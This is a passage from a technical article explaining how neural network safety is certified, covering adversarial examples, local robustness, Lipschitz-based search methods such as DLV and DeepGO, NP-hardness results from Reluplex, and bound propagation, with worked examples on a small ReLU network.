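# Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees: What Exact and Probabilistic Methods Can Certify

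## What a safety certificate for a neural network claims

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set. Its methods come from formal verification, the practice of proving that conventional software and hardware meet a specification. A proof covers the whole set of inputs, which is usually infinite, whereas a test runs the network on one input at a time. The proof is about the trained function itself, such as the arithmetic that turns a photograph into a label, and not about software that an AI system has written.

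Testing may not be enough to show that a neural network is safe. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) examined the network that had won the Nexar traffic light challenge, a contest to label dashboard-camera images as showing a red light, a green light or no light. The network had scored above 90% accuracy, but after they changed a single pixel in an image of a red light, it labelled the image green with 90% confidence. When a small change to a correctly classified input makes a network misclassify it, the altered input is called an adversarial example.

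The network can be made to mislabel other photographs too. Each photograph consists of 37,632 numbers (112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel). Across 1,000 photographs, a search program changed the label by altering 4.85 of these numbers on average, in about 0.3 seconds per image. When the search was limited to changes that would turn the label green, it succeeded on all 500 photographs that the network did not already label green. Kwiatkowska (2019) concedes in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that the example is somewhat artificial, because a real vehicle would also rely on other sensors.

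If the program had found no failure, one could still exist. With 256 levels per colour value, there are about 210 billion ways to change one pixel of one such photograph, and far more ways to change two. No program tries them all. Search programs instead use hints, such as the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, and can miss failures that lie elsewhere.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but classify other nearby inputs correctly. They then ran a strong gradient-based search from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps from each, followed by AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The searches missed 206 of the planted failures, which became the benchmark. Some of these failures lie in very thin regions of the input space. On one network, the planted inputs were on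 average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input, while the search region extended 0.5 in every direction. These networks take at most 75 numbers as input, compared with 37,632 for the traffic-light network. A search that finds no failures therefore does not establish that a network is safe. It amounts to a proof only if it checks every point in a finite grid of inputs and a separate argument rules out failures between the points.

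### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The output of layer i is z(i) = σ(W(i) z(i−1) + b(i)), where W(i) is the weight matrix, b(i) is the bias vector, σ is the activation function, and z(0) is the input x. Training sets the weights and biases. The most common activation function in verification research is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, and the network's decision is the class with the largest number.

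*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a running example of a network whose biases are all zero and whose two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −1 and 1.

- First hidden layer: z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Second hidden layer: z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2z2)
- Output: y1 = z3 and y2 = −2z3 − z4

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, the first hidden layer gives z1 = 1.5 and z2 = 0.5. The second gives z3 = ReLU(1.5 + 1.5) = 3 and z4 = ReLU(−1.5 + 1) = ReLU(−0.5) = 0. The outputs are y1 = 3 and y2 = −6, so the network assigns the input to class 1.

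That calculation is a test, so it covers only one point. A claim about all points needs a specification, which consists of a precondition that defines a set of inputs and a postcondition that the output must meet on all of them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] as the precondition and y1 ≥ y2 as the postcondition. Both z3 and z4 are ReLU outputs, so neither can be negative. Therefore y1 = z3 is at least zero and y2 = −2z3 − z4 is at most zero for every input, which proves that the specification holds on the whole square. This proof supports a certificate, which is a verified statement that a given network meets a given specification, together with its assumptions and any probability or confidence attached to it.

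If the postcondition were y1 > y2, the specification would be false for the same network and the same inputs, because the two outputs can tie. At x1 = −1, x2 = 0, every hidden neuron is at zero and both outputs are zero. The same happens wherever x1 ≤ −|x2|, a triangle that fills a quarter of the square.

Verification tools usually work from the negation of the property they are checking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for such tools, in which each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification file describes a counterexample, here an input in the square with y1 < y2. A tool proves the property by showing that no such input exists, and disproves it by finding one, which anyone can then check. If the tool runs out of time or stops without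 an answer, the property remains open.

### Distance, local robustness and the maximal safe radius

For images, nobody knows how to write down a precondition such as "every photograph of a red light". Most research therefore uses a narrower specification called local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. A certificate for one photograph does not extend to the next one. Kwiatkowska notes that researchers usually estimate robustness over the whole input space by averaging local results over a test set.

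"Distance" can mean several things, and the choice determines which changes a certificate covers:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. All inputs within a given L-infinity distance of a point form a box.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, so the region is a ball.
- The L0 distance counts how many numbers changed, and ignores by how much.

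The one-pixel change to the traffic light alters at most three of the image's 37,632 numbers, so it is tiny in L0, but it can be close to the largest possible change in L-infinity because the search program pushed the numbers it altered to the end of their range. A certificate for every image within a small L-infinity distance, say 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, would be valid but would not cover that image. None of these distances tracks meaning very well. Kwiatkowska and Zhang accept them as stand-ins for minor visual changes and list robustness to changes in lighting or to movement of an object as an open challenge.

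One can also leave the distance open and look for the maximal safe radius of an input, which is the largest distance around it within which no input changes the decision. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on this radius, and any distance at which local robustness has been proved is a lower bound.

The small network illustrates this at the same starting point, x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, if a tie counts as losing the decision. In L-infinity, every distance below 1 is safe, because x1 stays above zero and ties occur only where x1 is zero or negative. At distance 1, the box reaches the point (0, 0), where the outputs tie. In L2, the nearest tie is the same point, at a distance of about 1.12. In L0, changing a single input can lose the decision, since lowering x1 alone to −0.5 produces a tie.

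### Sound methods and complete methods

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers "proved" or "disproved" and never "unknown". A method that is both sound and complete is called exact. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, recasts the problem as an optimisation, which makes the difference between the two qualities easier to see. For each rival class, the margin is the output for the correct class minus the output for the rival. If the minimum margin over the whole region is positive for every rival, the network is robust there. A procedure that computes this minimum exactly gives a definite answer in every case. A faster procedure computes only a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive for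 every rival, the network is proved robust. If a bound is negative, the true minimum might still be positive, so the procedure has to return "unknown". In the small network, the margin y1 − y2 = 3z3 + z4 has a minimum of exactly 0 over the square, which is just enough to satisfy the specification y1 ≥ y2. A procedure that computed a lower bound of −3 would be sound but would fail to prove the specification.

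Authors use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. Li and colleagues count a certificate for a truly robust input as a true positive, so they call a method complete if it has no false negatives. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, treats an alarm as the positive result, so it describes the same property as having no false positives.

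Competition scoring gives some idea of how researchers weigh the two qualities. In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The large penalty seems about right for a technology whose purpose is assurance. However, soundness in the definition belongs to the mathematical method, and the program that implements the method can still contain errors.

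### Two questions behind the word "probabilistic"

The certificates described so far are deterministic. Each covers every input in the region, for one network with fixed weights, and involves no probability. Many other certificates do involve probability, and the literature calls nearly all of them probabilistic. That label conflates two separate questions.

Safety certificates differ partly in what, if anything, they treat as random. The input is random when the claim concerns the share of a region on which the network behaves well. The weights are random in a Bayesian neural network, where they follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. In randomised smoothing, the designer adds random noise to the input, and the system takes the majority decision over many noisy copies of the same input.

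The other question is how the reported number was obtained. A proved probability bound is a bound on a probability, derived by proof and therefore free of sampling error. A statistical certificate is a bound computed from random samples, and it has at most a stated small probability of being wrong. The table gives an example of each combination. The examples are illustrations, except for the two entries about the small network.

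| What is random | Proved | Estimated from samples, with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every input in the square gives y1 ≥ y2 | No such certificate: samples can refute a claim about every input but cannot establish it |
| The input | At least 94.3% of the square, by area, gives y1 ≥ y2 | 4,603 random inputs produce no failure, so with 99% confidence fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail |
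| The weights | A calculation without sampling shows that the decision on one image is robust with probability at least 90% | 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn networks pass an exact robustness check, so with 99% confidence the probability is at least 90% |
| Noise added on purpose | The noise has only four possible values, so a program runs all four and obtains the vote shares exactly | Thousands of noisy copies of an image show, with 99.9% confidence, that the majority decision holds for every image within a stated distance |

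Kwiatkowska and Zhang computed the 94.3% figure with a method that builds up a region of inputs guaranteed to satisfy the postcondition. The hand proof above shows that the true share is 100%. The two results are consistent because 94.3% is a lower bound, and a proved bound can be far from the true value.

If 0.1% or more of the inputs failed, each random input would pass with probability at most 0.999, and all 4,603 would pass with probability at most 0.999 to the power 4,603, which is just under 1%. Seeing no failures therefore rules out a failure rate of 0.1% or more with 99% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works equally well for a very large network. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this general idea in a tool called PROVERO, which runs tests until it has enough to support a probabilistic claim. PROVERO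 only needs to be able to query the network, and it applies to both deterministic and randomized networks. However, the certificate allows some inputs to fail. A network that passes all 4,603 tests could still have a small region of failing inputs, like those in *SoundnessBench*, that an attacker might eventually find.

A figure of 99% can mean three different things. If the input is random, up to 1% of the region may fail, and the same inputs will fail every time. If the weights are random, up to 1% of the networks one might draw, weighted by their probability, may lack the property. If 99% is the confidence level of a statistical certificate, the method produces a false certificate in at most 1% of its runs. A single certificate can involve more than one of these.

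Published definitions of "probabilistic" do not always distinguish how a guarantee was obtained from what is random in it. Li and colleagues define the term by how the guarantee was obtained. They call a verification method probabilistic when it may wrongly certify a non-robust input with some small probability, and they include randomised smoothing in this category. Kwiatkowska uses "probabilistic guarantees" mainly for a probability over the network's weights, so her use concerns what is random. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader who assumes they mean the same thing will misread one of them.

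### Kwiatkowska's programme of 2019

Kwiatkowska's 2019 invited paper for the International Conference on Concurrency Theory (CONCUR) is five pages long and contains no new experiments. It is useful for how it orders the work of her group and others. She argues that deep learning is unstable under small changes to its input, and that companies are putting it into systems where a fault can kill people. Heuristic search can expose this instability but cannot certify its absence. Verification is meant to provide that certification, and her account of it has two stages.

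The deterministic stage assumes a trained network with fixed weights. Kwiatkowska lists several ways to obtain a guarantee: encoding the whole network as constraints for a solver, exhaustively searching a discretised region, computing the set of outputs the network can reach, and computing upper and lower bounds on the maximal safe radius. She describes a method that treats computing these bounds as a game between two players. It can stop at any time with valid bounds, and they approach the exact value as it continues.

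The probabilistic stage accounts for the uncertainty that remains after training on limited data. A single set of weights does not show this uncertainty, but a Bayesian neural network represents it as a distribution over weights. The aim is then to find the probability, under this distribution, that the decision stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of an input. Computing that probability exactly is intractable, so the method she describes estimates it by sampling. Each draw from the distribution gives an ordinary network with fixed weights, which a deterministic verifier checks, so the probabilistic stage does not replace the deterministic one. The share of draws that pass is a statistical estimate of the probability.

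She closes by calling for probabilistic guarantees that properly account for the learning process. A manufacturer that ships a single network with frozen weights could reasonably object that it needs a certificate for that network, not a probability over networks it might have trained instead. The objection is much weaker when the deployed system is itself Bayesian and uses its uncertainty to decide when to hand control to a person or a fallback.

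Progress on the two stages has been uneven. By 2023, according to Kwiatkowska and Zhang, networks with fixed weights had several public tools and an established competition, though certification was still limited to low-dimensional models. They reported that methods for Bayesian neural networks were at an early stage and did not scale beyond small networks, and that standard Bayesian training tends to understate the uncertainty it is supposed to measure.

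## Kwiatkowska's deterministic guarantees from discretised search and Lipschitz bounds

Between 2016 and 2018, Kwiatkowska and her co-authors published four deterministic methods that check finitely many points and use a separate argument to rule out failures between them. The earliest searches a region in small steps and assumes that no step skips over a change in the network's decision. Its successors assume a limit on how fast the network's output can change and use it to calculate the largest possible error between checked points. The researchers hoped to verify networks with far more than the few hundred neurons that constraint solvers such as Reluplex could handle at the time.

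### Exhaustive search in small steps

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained network, one image, and a region around the image in which a person would give every point the same label. They also need a set of manipulations, which are small changes that should not alter the label. A manipulation could in principle represent a scratch or a different camera angle, but in their implementation each one adds a fixed step to some values, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged.

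The search applies every manipulation to the image, then every manipulation to each result, and follows each path until it leaves the region. The paths form a tree with finitely many points. If all of these points have the same label, the continuous region is safe under three conditions:

- The tree is complete, which means that it branches for every available manipulation at every point.
- The tree is covering, which means that the boxes between each point and its successors together fill the region.
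- Every manipulation is minimal, which means that no smaller step along the way reaches a label different from the labels at both ends.

Completeness and coverage are easy to ensure, but minimality is much harder because it is a claim about points that the search never visits. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is not practical. Digital images avoid this problem because each colour value has only 256 levels, so a search in steps of one level skips no values. The certificate then covers every image in the region that a file can store, though not the continuous region. But this can require a very large search. If ten colour values may each move by up to five levels in either direction, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion, images to check.

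The smallest experiment shows that, without minimality, the search can miss points with a different label. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and it classifies points as above or below a curve with more than 99% accuracy. The region was a square with sides of length 2 around the point (3.59, 1.11). The search checked the centre and eight points one unit away, and found the same label at all nine. But the square also contains points with the other label, so a certificate for the whole square would have been false.

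The tool, DLV, found the missing label change by moving to the first hidden layer, where it varied two of the 20 neurons by about 3.5 in each direction and reached a point with the other label. Once a layer passes, DLV picks a region in the next layer that covers the previous region, and a set of finer steps that can be chained together to reproduce each of the previous steps. It chooses both with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver also looks for an input that would produce a given hidden-layer point, and DLV discards points that no input can produce.

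Exact refinement led to steps so small that the search became impractical, so DLV accepts steps that match the previous layer only to a chosen precision. It also varies only a subset of neurons, preferring those whose values are furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues ran it on a laptop against image classifiers of increasing size.

| Dataset | Parameters in the network | Neurons varied | Outcome |
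|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 600,810 | Up to 150 of 21,632 in the first hidden layer | For most images the label changed within 100 neuron changes; finding an example took up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | Up to 500 in the first hidden layer | Adversarial examples took between seconds and 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (large colour photographs) | 138,357,544 | Up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 in the second layer | One street sign changed label after 6,346 neuron changes; no change turned up for another |

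In most of these results, DLV found a failure rather than proving a region safe. When it varied at most 40 neurons on MNIST, it reached the output layer without finding a label change and reported the images safe. The ImageNet result is much weaker than it may look, because no program can try every combination when each of 20,000 neurons can go up, go down or stay put. DLV instead splits the neurons into groups, called features, and treats the groups as independent. For forty two-way choices split into four groups of ten, this replaces about a trillion combinations with four searches of 1,024 each, but it can miss a label change that needs neurons from several groups at once. For the street signs, DLV also followed only one order of features, so "safe" there means only that one limited search found no label change.

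### How a Lipschitz constant closes the gaps

A function w is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that |w(x) − w(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. The constant K bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes. Common layers, including those with ReLU, sigmoid or softmax functions, are all Lipschitz continuous, and multiplying their constants gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

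The Lipschitz constant K bounds the error of a grid search. Suppose neighbouring grid points are s apart along each axis and distance is measured in L-infinity. Every input is then within s/2 of some grid point, so its output differs from the output at that point by at most Ks/2. If M is the largest output on the grid, the true maximum lies between M and M + Ks/2. The same argument works in L2, but the distance to the nearest grid point can be as large as s√n/2 for n input dimensions, so the error bound also grows with n.

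In the small two-input network, the first output is y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3 ReLU(x1 − x2). Where it is steepest, it equals 4x1 − 2x2 or 3x1 − 3x2. If both inputs move by a distance d in the worst directions, y1 changes by 6d, so its Lipschitz constant is 6 in the L-infinity norm. The largest grid value is 6, at the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1. With grid spacing s, every point in the square is within s/2 of a grid point, so y1 is at most 6 + 6s/2. Proving that y1 never exceeds 6.5 this way requires a spacing of at most 1/6. Each axis has length 2, so a spacing of 1/6 gives 13 points per axis and 169 evaluations in total.

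With ten inputs at the same spacing, the grid would have 13^10 points, or about 1.4 × 10^11. Checking them all at a million evaluations per second would take about 38 hours. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so its grid would be far larger.

A loose Lipschitz constant requires a finer grid. In the small network, multiplying the layer limits gives 2 × 4 = 8 instead of 6. The proof remains valid but needs a spacing of 1/8, which means 17 points per axis and 289 evaluations. With ten inputs, the looser constant would make the grid about 15 times larger.

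### Output ranges by nested optimisation

An even grid samples parts of the region that cannot contain the maximum as densely as parts that can. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, choose the points adaptively instead. Their tool, DeepGO, takes a network, a box of inputs and a Lipschitz-continuous function of the outputs, such as the network's confidence in one class. It returns the function's smallest and largest values over the box, to within a chosen tolerance. Because the function is continuous, it also reaches every value in between.

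With one input, the search for the maximum works as follows:

1. Evaluate the function at both ends of the interval.
2. Draw lines that rise at slope K from each evaluated point towards its neighbours. The function cannot exceed these lines, which meet in a peak between each pair of neighbours.
3. Evaluate the function at the position of the highest peak. Two lower peaks then replace it.
4. Repeat until the highest peak is within the tolerance of the largest value found.

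The search for the minimum works the same way, with lower bounds in place of upper bounds. As an example of the search for the maximum, consider the small network with x2 fixed at 0.5, x1 ranging from −1 to 1, and K = 6. The output is 0 at x1 = −1 and 3 at x1 = 1, and the upper-bound lines from these points meet at 7.5, above x1 = 0.25. Evaluating the network there gives 0.75, which replaces the peak with two peaks of 4.125. Evaluating under both of these lowers the highest peak to about 3.19. These five evaluations show that the maximum lies between 3 and 3.19. A uniform grid with the same constant would need 33 evaluations for the same precision.

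With several inputs, DeepGO nests one-dimensional searches. An outer search varies the first input, and each of its evaluations requires a complete inner search over the remaining inputs. The errors from each level add up, so the total error grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially. If each one-dimensional search took ten evaluations, a search over eight inputs would take 100 million.

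The number of neurons does not appear in that count. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs varied, whereas the complexity of constraint-based methods depends on the number of hidden neurons. In their hardness argument, they encode a logical formula in a network with one input per variable, so that the output can fall below zero only if some assignment of truth values satisfies it. To compare speeds, they trained six networks, each with two inputs and one output, and computed each network's output range with both inputs ranging from 0 to 10.

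| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | Timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | Timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | Timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | Timeout | 15.1 s |

SHERLOCK combines local search with mixed-integer programming. The DeepGO times come from a notebook computer, while the authors copied the other times from an earlier paper that used a 23-core workstation. The comparison favours DeepGO in one important respect, since two inputs are a very easy case for a method limited by the number of inputs. Network size also matters more than the number of evaluations suggests, because each evaluation of a larger network takes longer and a Lipschitz constant obtained by multiplying per-layer bounds usually grows with depth.

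Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They tested 20 images and four features of eight pixels each, letting every pixel in a feature range from black to white. For one image of a zero, confidence in the correct label was originally 99.95% and ranged from 74.36% to 99.98% over all settings of one feature. Confidences sum to 100%, so no other label could exceed 25.64%, and the decision was safe for that feature. For an image of a nine, changing another feature could lower the 19-layer network's confidence to 1.8%, while a different network's confidence stayed above 94.2% under the same changes. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and feature. The ranges are more informative than a yes or no because they show how close each network comes to failing.

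The guarantee holds only if K is an upper limit on the slope. To speed up the search, DeepGO can set K to the steepest slope between points it has already evaluated, multiplied by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues justify this in the limit of infinitely many points. A real search stops after finitely many, and an estimate that is too low can produce a false certificate. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same nested search and update rule. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) applies Lipschitz optimisation to networks that steer a physical system. If the controller and the model of the system are both Lipschitz continuous, the system's later state is a Lipschitz continuous function of its starting state, so the search can bound the states the system reaches.

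### A two-player game for the maximal safe radius

DeepGO must be given a region before it can start. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020, first circulated in 2018), Wu, Wicker and colleagues instead search for the maximal safe radius. They place a grid over the inputs around an image and turn the search into a two-player game. One player picks a feature, which is a group of input numbers such as a patch of the image, and the other changes numbers in that feature by a grid step. The players take turns until the label changes or the image leaves the allowed region.

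If both players try to keep the final image as close as possible to the original, the value of the game is the distance D to the nearest misclassified grid point. In a competitive version, the player who picks features tries to make that distance large, and the game's value measures how robust the individual features are.

The Lipschitz constants bound the true radius r in terms of D. Let h be the greatest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. The margin between two classes can change by at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants times the distance moved. If the winning class at every grid point leads each rival by more than this sum times h, every input has the same label as its nearest grid point. The nearest adversarial example therefore has a misclassified grid point within h of it, so D is at most r + h. A misclassified grid point is also an adversarial example, so D is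 at least r. Together these give D − h ≤ r ≤ D.

The margin is zero at a decision boundary, so grid points next to the boundary will normally violate the margin condition. In practice, one can apply the condition outward from the image and certify the region as far as it holds. In the small network, for example, the margin y1 − y2 is 9 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, and the two Lipschitz constants are 6 and 16. Evaluating the network at that point alone certifies an L-infinity radius of 9/(6 + 16) = 9/22, or about 0.41. The maximal safe radius there is 1 if a tie counts as losing.

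Certifying a radius closer to 1 takes many more evaluations. The smallest margin within distance r of this input is 6(1 − r), so an even grid needs a spacing below 12(1 − r)/22. This limit is about 0.055 for a radius of 0.9 and about 0.0055 for 0.99. Each tenfold reduction in 1 − r multiplies the number of grid points by about 100 with two inputs and by about 10^n with n inputs.

Wu and colleagues compute the two bounds with different algorithms. For the upper bound they use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays the game to the end many times and favours moves that have led to close adversarial examples. The nearest adversarial example found so far is always a valid upper bound, even if the Lipschitz constants are wrong.

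The lower bound comes from A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of partly changed images and always extends the one with the smallest estimated total distance to a misclassification. The estimate must be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true distance, so no misclassified grid point can lie closer than the smallest estimate on the list. Subtracting h from that estimate gives a lower bound for the continuous region. The Lipschitz constants can supply an admissible estimate in the same way that they certified 0.41 from one evaluation above.

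On a finite grid, both searches eventually reach D. When Wu and colleagues compared their tool with other attack programs, they used an inadmissible A*, which can overestimate the remaining distance, so those results are only upper bounds. The method does find close failures. On a traffic-sign network, a change of Euclidean length 0.88 switched the classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". The computation needed to raise the lower bound until it meets the upper bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

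### What feature selection leaves uncertified

Feature selection helps because the computation in all of these cases grows exponentially with the number of varied inputs. With 13 points per axis, a grid over eight pixels has about 816 million points, while one over all 196 pixels of a shrunken MNIST image has about 10^218. Restricting the search to eight pixels makes the problem tractable, and the result is still a guarantee for changes to those pixels.

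The other 188 pixels, however, stay fixed. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose eight pixels out of 196, and the DeepGO experiments cover four of them. The certificates also don't apply to faint changes to every pixel at once, such as a slight increase or decrease in brightness.

Certifying each feature separately does not certify changes to both together. The small network at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 is an example, with each input allowed to move by up to 1.2 within the square. If only x1 moves, it can fall to −0.2, and the network still outputs class 1. The network also outputs class 1 everywhere if only x2 moves. If both move, the inputs can reach (0, 0), where the outputs tie.

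The game does not necessarily have this gap. If the features together cover the image, one player can switch between them, so no combination is excluded. Good features then help the tree search quickly find failures close to the original image. They reduce the work of computing the lower bound much less, because A* still has to account for the unpromising moves.

### Checking every small set of pixels

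Checking every set of pixels up to a certain size avoids the need to choose features. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) do this for the L0 (Hamming) distance in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They define global robustness as the average maximal safe radius over a test set.

Their tool, L0-TRE, starts with single pixels, then moves on to pairs and triples. For each set of t pixels, it tries a grid of values and records the largest drop in confidence in the correct label. If the worst of these changes leaves the label intact, the lower bound rises to t. If the label changes, the search for that image ends. For the upper bound, the tool combines the most damaging changes until the label flips, then removes any that are unnecessary. It evaluates many images and pixel sets in parallel on a graphics processor.

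On 5,300 MNIST images of 14 by 14 pixels, the average settled at 2.1 pixels after the tool had considered sets of up to three pixels. The midpoint of the bounds was already 1.97 after the single-pixel stage, which took less than 0.1 seconds per image. On a network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons, the tool considered sets of up to two pixels in 2,400 full-size images and obtained tight estimates for most of them. Used as an attack, L0-TRE was about 1,050 times faster than DLV on MNIST and found adversarial examples at distances comparable to those from the game.

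These averages are useful estimates, but the lower bounds need qualification. Values between the sampled grid points are safe only if the margin is large enough for the Lipschitz constant and the grid spacing. With more than two classes, the test for a label change can also be unreliable, because it examines only the change that most lowers confidence in the correct label. The label stays the same after a drop to 0.40 if two other classes have 0.30 each, but changes after a smaller drop to 0.45 if another class has 0.55. Tracking the correct label's margin over each other class would avoid this problem.

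The method is also still limited to small numbers of pixels. A 14 by 14 image has 19,110 pairs of pixels and about 1.2 million triples. A full-size MNIST image has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and each triple needs its own three-dimensional grid.

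## Exact verification by constraint solving and branch and bound

Lipschitz methods treat a network as a function with a limited slope, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. Exact verifiers work with the individual neurons. Once we fix which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, a ReLU network is a linear function. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, can then find its largest output exactly. But a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2^n on/off patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking every pattern.

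### Why the problem is hard in general

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a specification is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a long list of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from one of these, called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. They turn the formula into a network as follows:

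- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not c" becomes 1 − c.
- A clause with the values p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0.
- The output is the sum of the clauses.

For "a or b or not c", the clause simplifies to 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 only when a and b are false and c is true. With m clauses, the output reaches m exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could decide whether the output always stays below m would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

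Fractional inputs would break this encoding. For example, no assignment satisfies all eight clauses that combine a, b and c with every possible pattern of "not", yet setting every input to 0.5 makes each clause equal to 1. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x and a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But an input of 0.5 gives 0, so it passes. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out and repair flaws in this step and in another part of the proof. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this step, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

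The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding the on/off state of every ReLU neuron. Once these states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The full problem is therefore tractable for any class of networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, however many inputs they have.

Other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness for such shallow networks to essentially any input region that is not flat. Having few inputs does not make the problem easy in general either. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), essentially no algorithm's running time can scale better with the number of inputs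 than that of brute-force enumeration.

Exact verification can stay hard even when random noise keeps the weights from lining up exactly. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on all of these noisy networks. The proof encodes 3-SAT with four ReLU neurons per clause, and the gap between a satisfiable formula and a badly unsatisfiable one grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise grows at the same rate but stays smaller than the gap, so it almost never changes the answer.

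The theorems rule out a method that is exact and fast on every network, but they don't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Soltanalian states that the noise result does not establish anything about typical trained networks. Verification is easy when no ReLU neuron switches between on and off anywhere in the region, because the network is linear there and a single formula gives its maximum.

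### Bound propagation

A ReLU neuron is unstable if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Verifiers find the unstable neurons by bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, from the input region to the output. Sometimes the bounds on the output already prove the specification.

The simplest version tracks an interval for each neuron. Suppose the task is to prove that y1 ≤ 6.5 in the small network when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2. Then z1 + 3z2 lies between 0 and 8, which gives y1 ≤ 8. The true maximum is 6, so the specification holds, but a bound of 8 does not prove it. The bound is loose because it combines the maximum values of z1 and z2, which no single input can produce together. The maximum of z1 occurs only at x1 = x2 = 1,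 and the maximum of z2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. Let h be the value that enters an unstable ReLU neuron, with bounds l < 0 < u. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang set out, two straight lines then enclose the neuron's output:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, at h = l and h = u, and the graph never rises above it. Stable neurons need no relaxation, because their output is either always h or always 0 between l and u.

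For z1 and z2, the bounds are l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h/2 + 1. This gives z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and z2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The value entering z3 is never negative, so y1 = z1 + 3z2, and adding the first bound to three times the second gives y1 ≤ 2x1 − x2 + 4. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, here x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where the bound is 7. At that corner x1 + x2 = 0, so z1 is 0 but its upper bound is 1, which accounts for the whole difference between 7 and the true maximum of 6.

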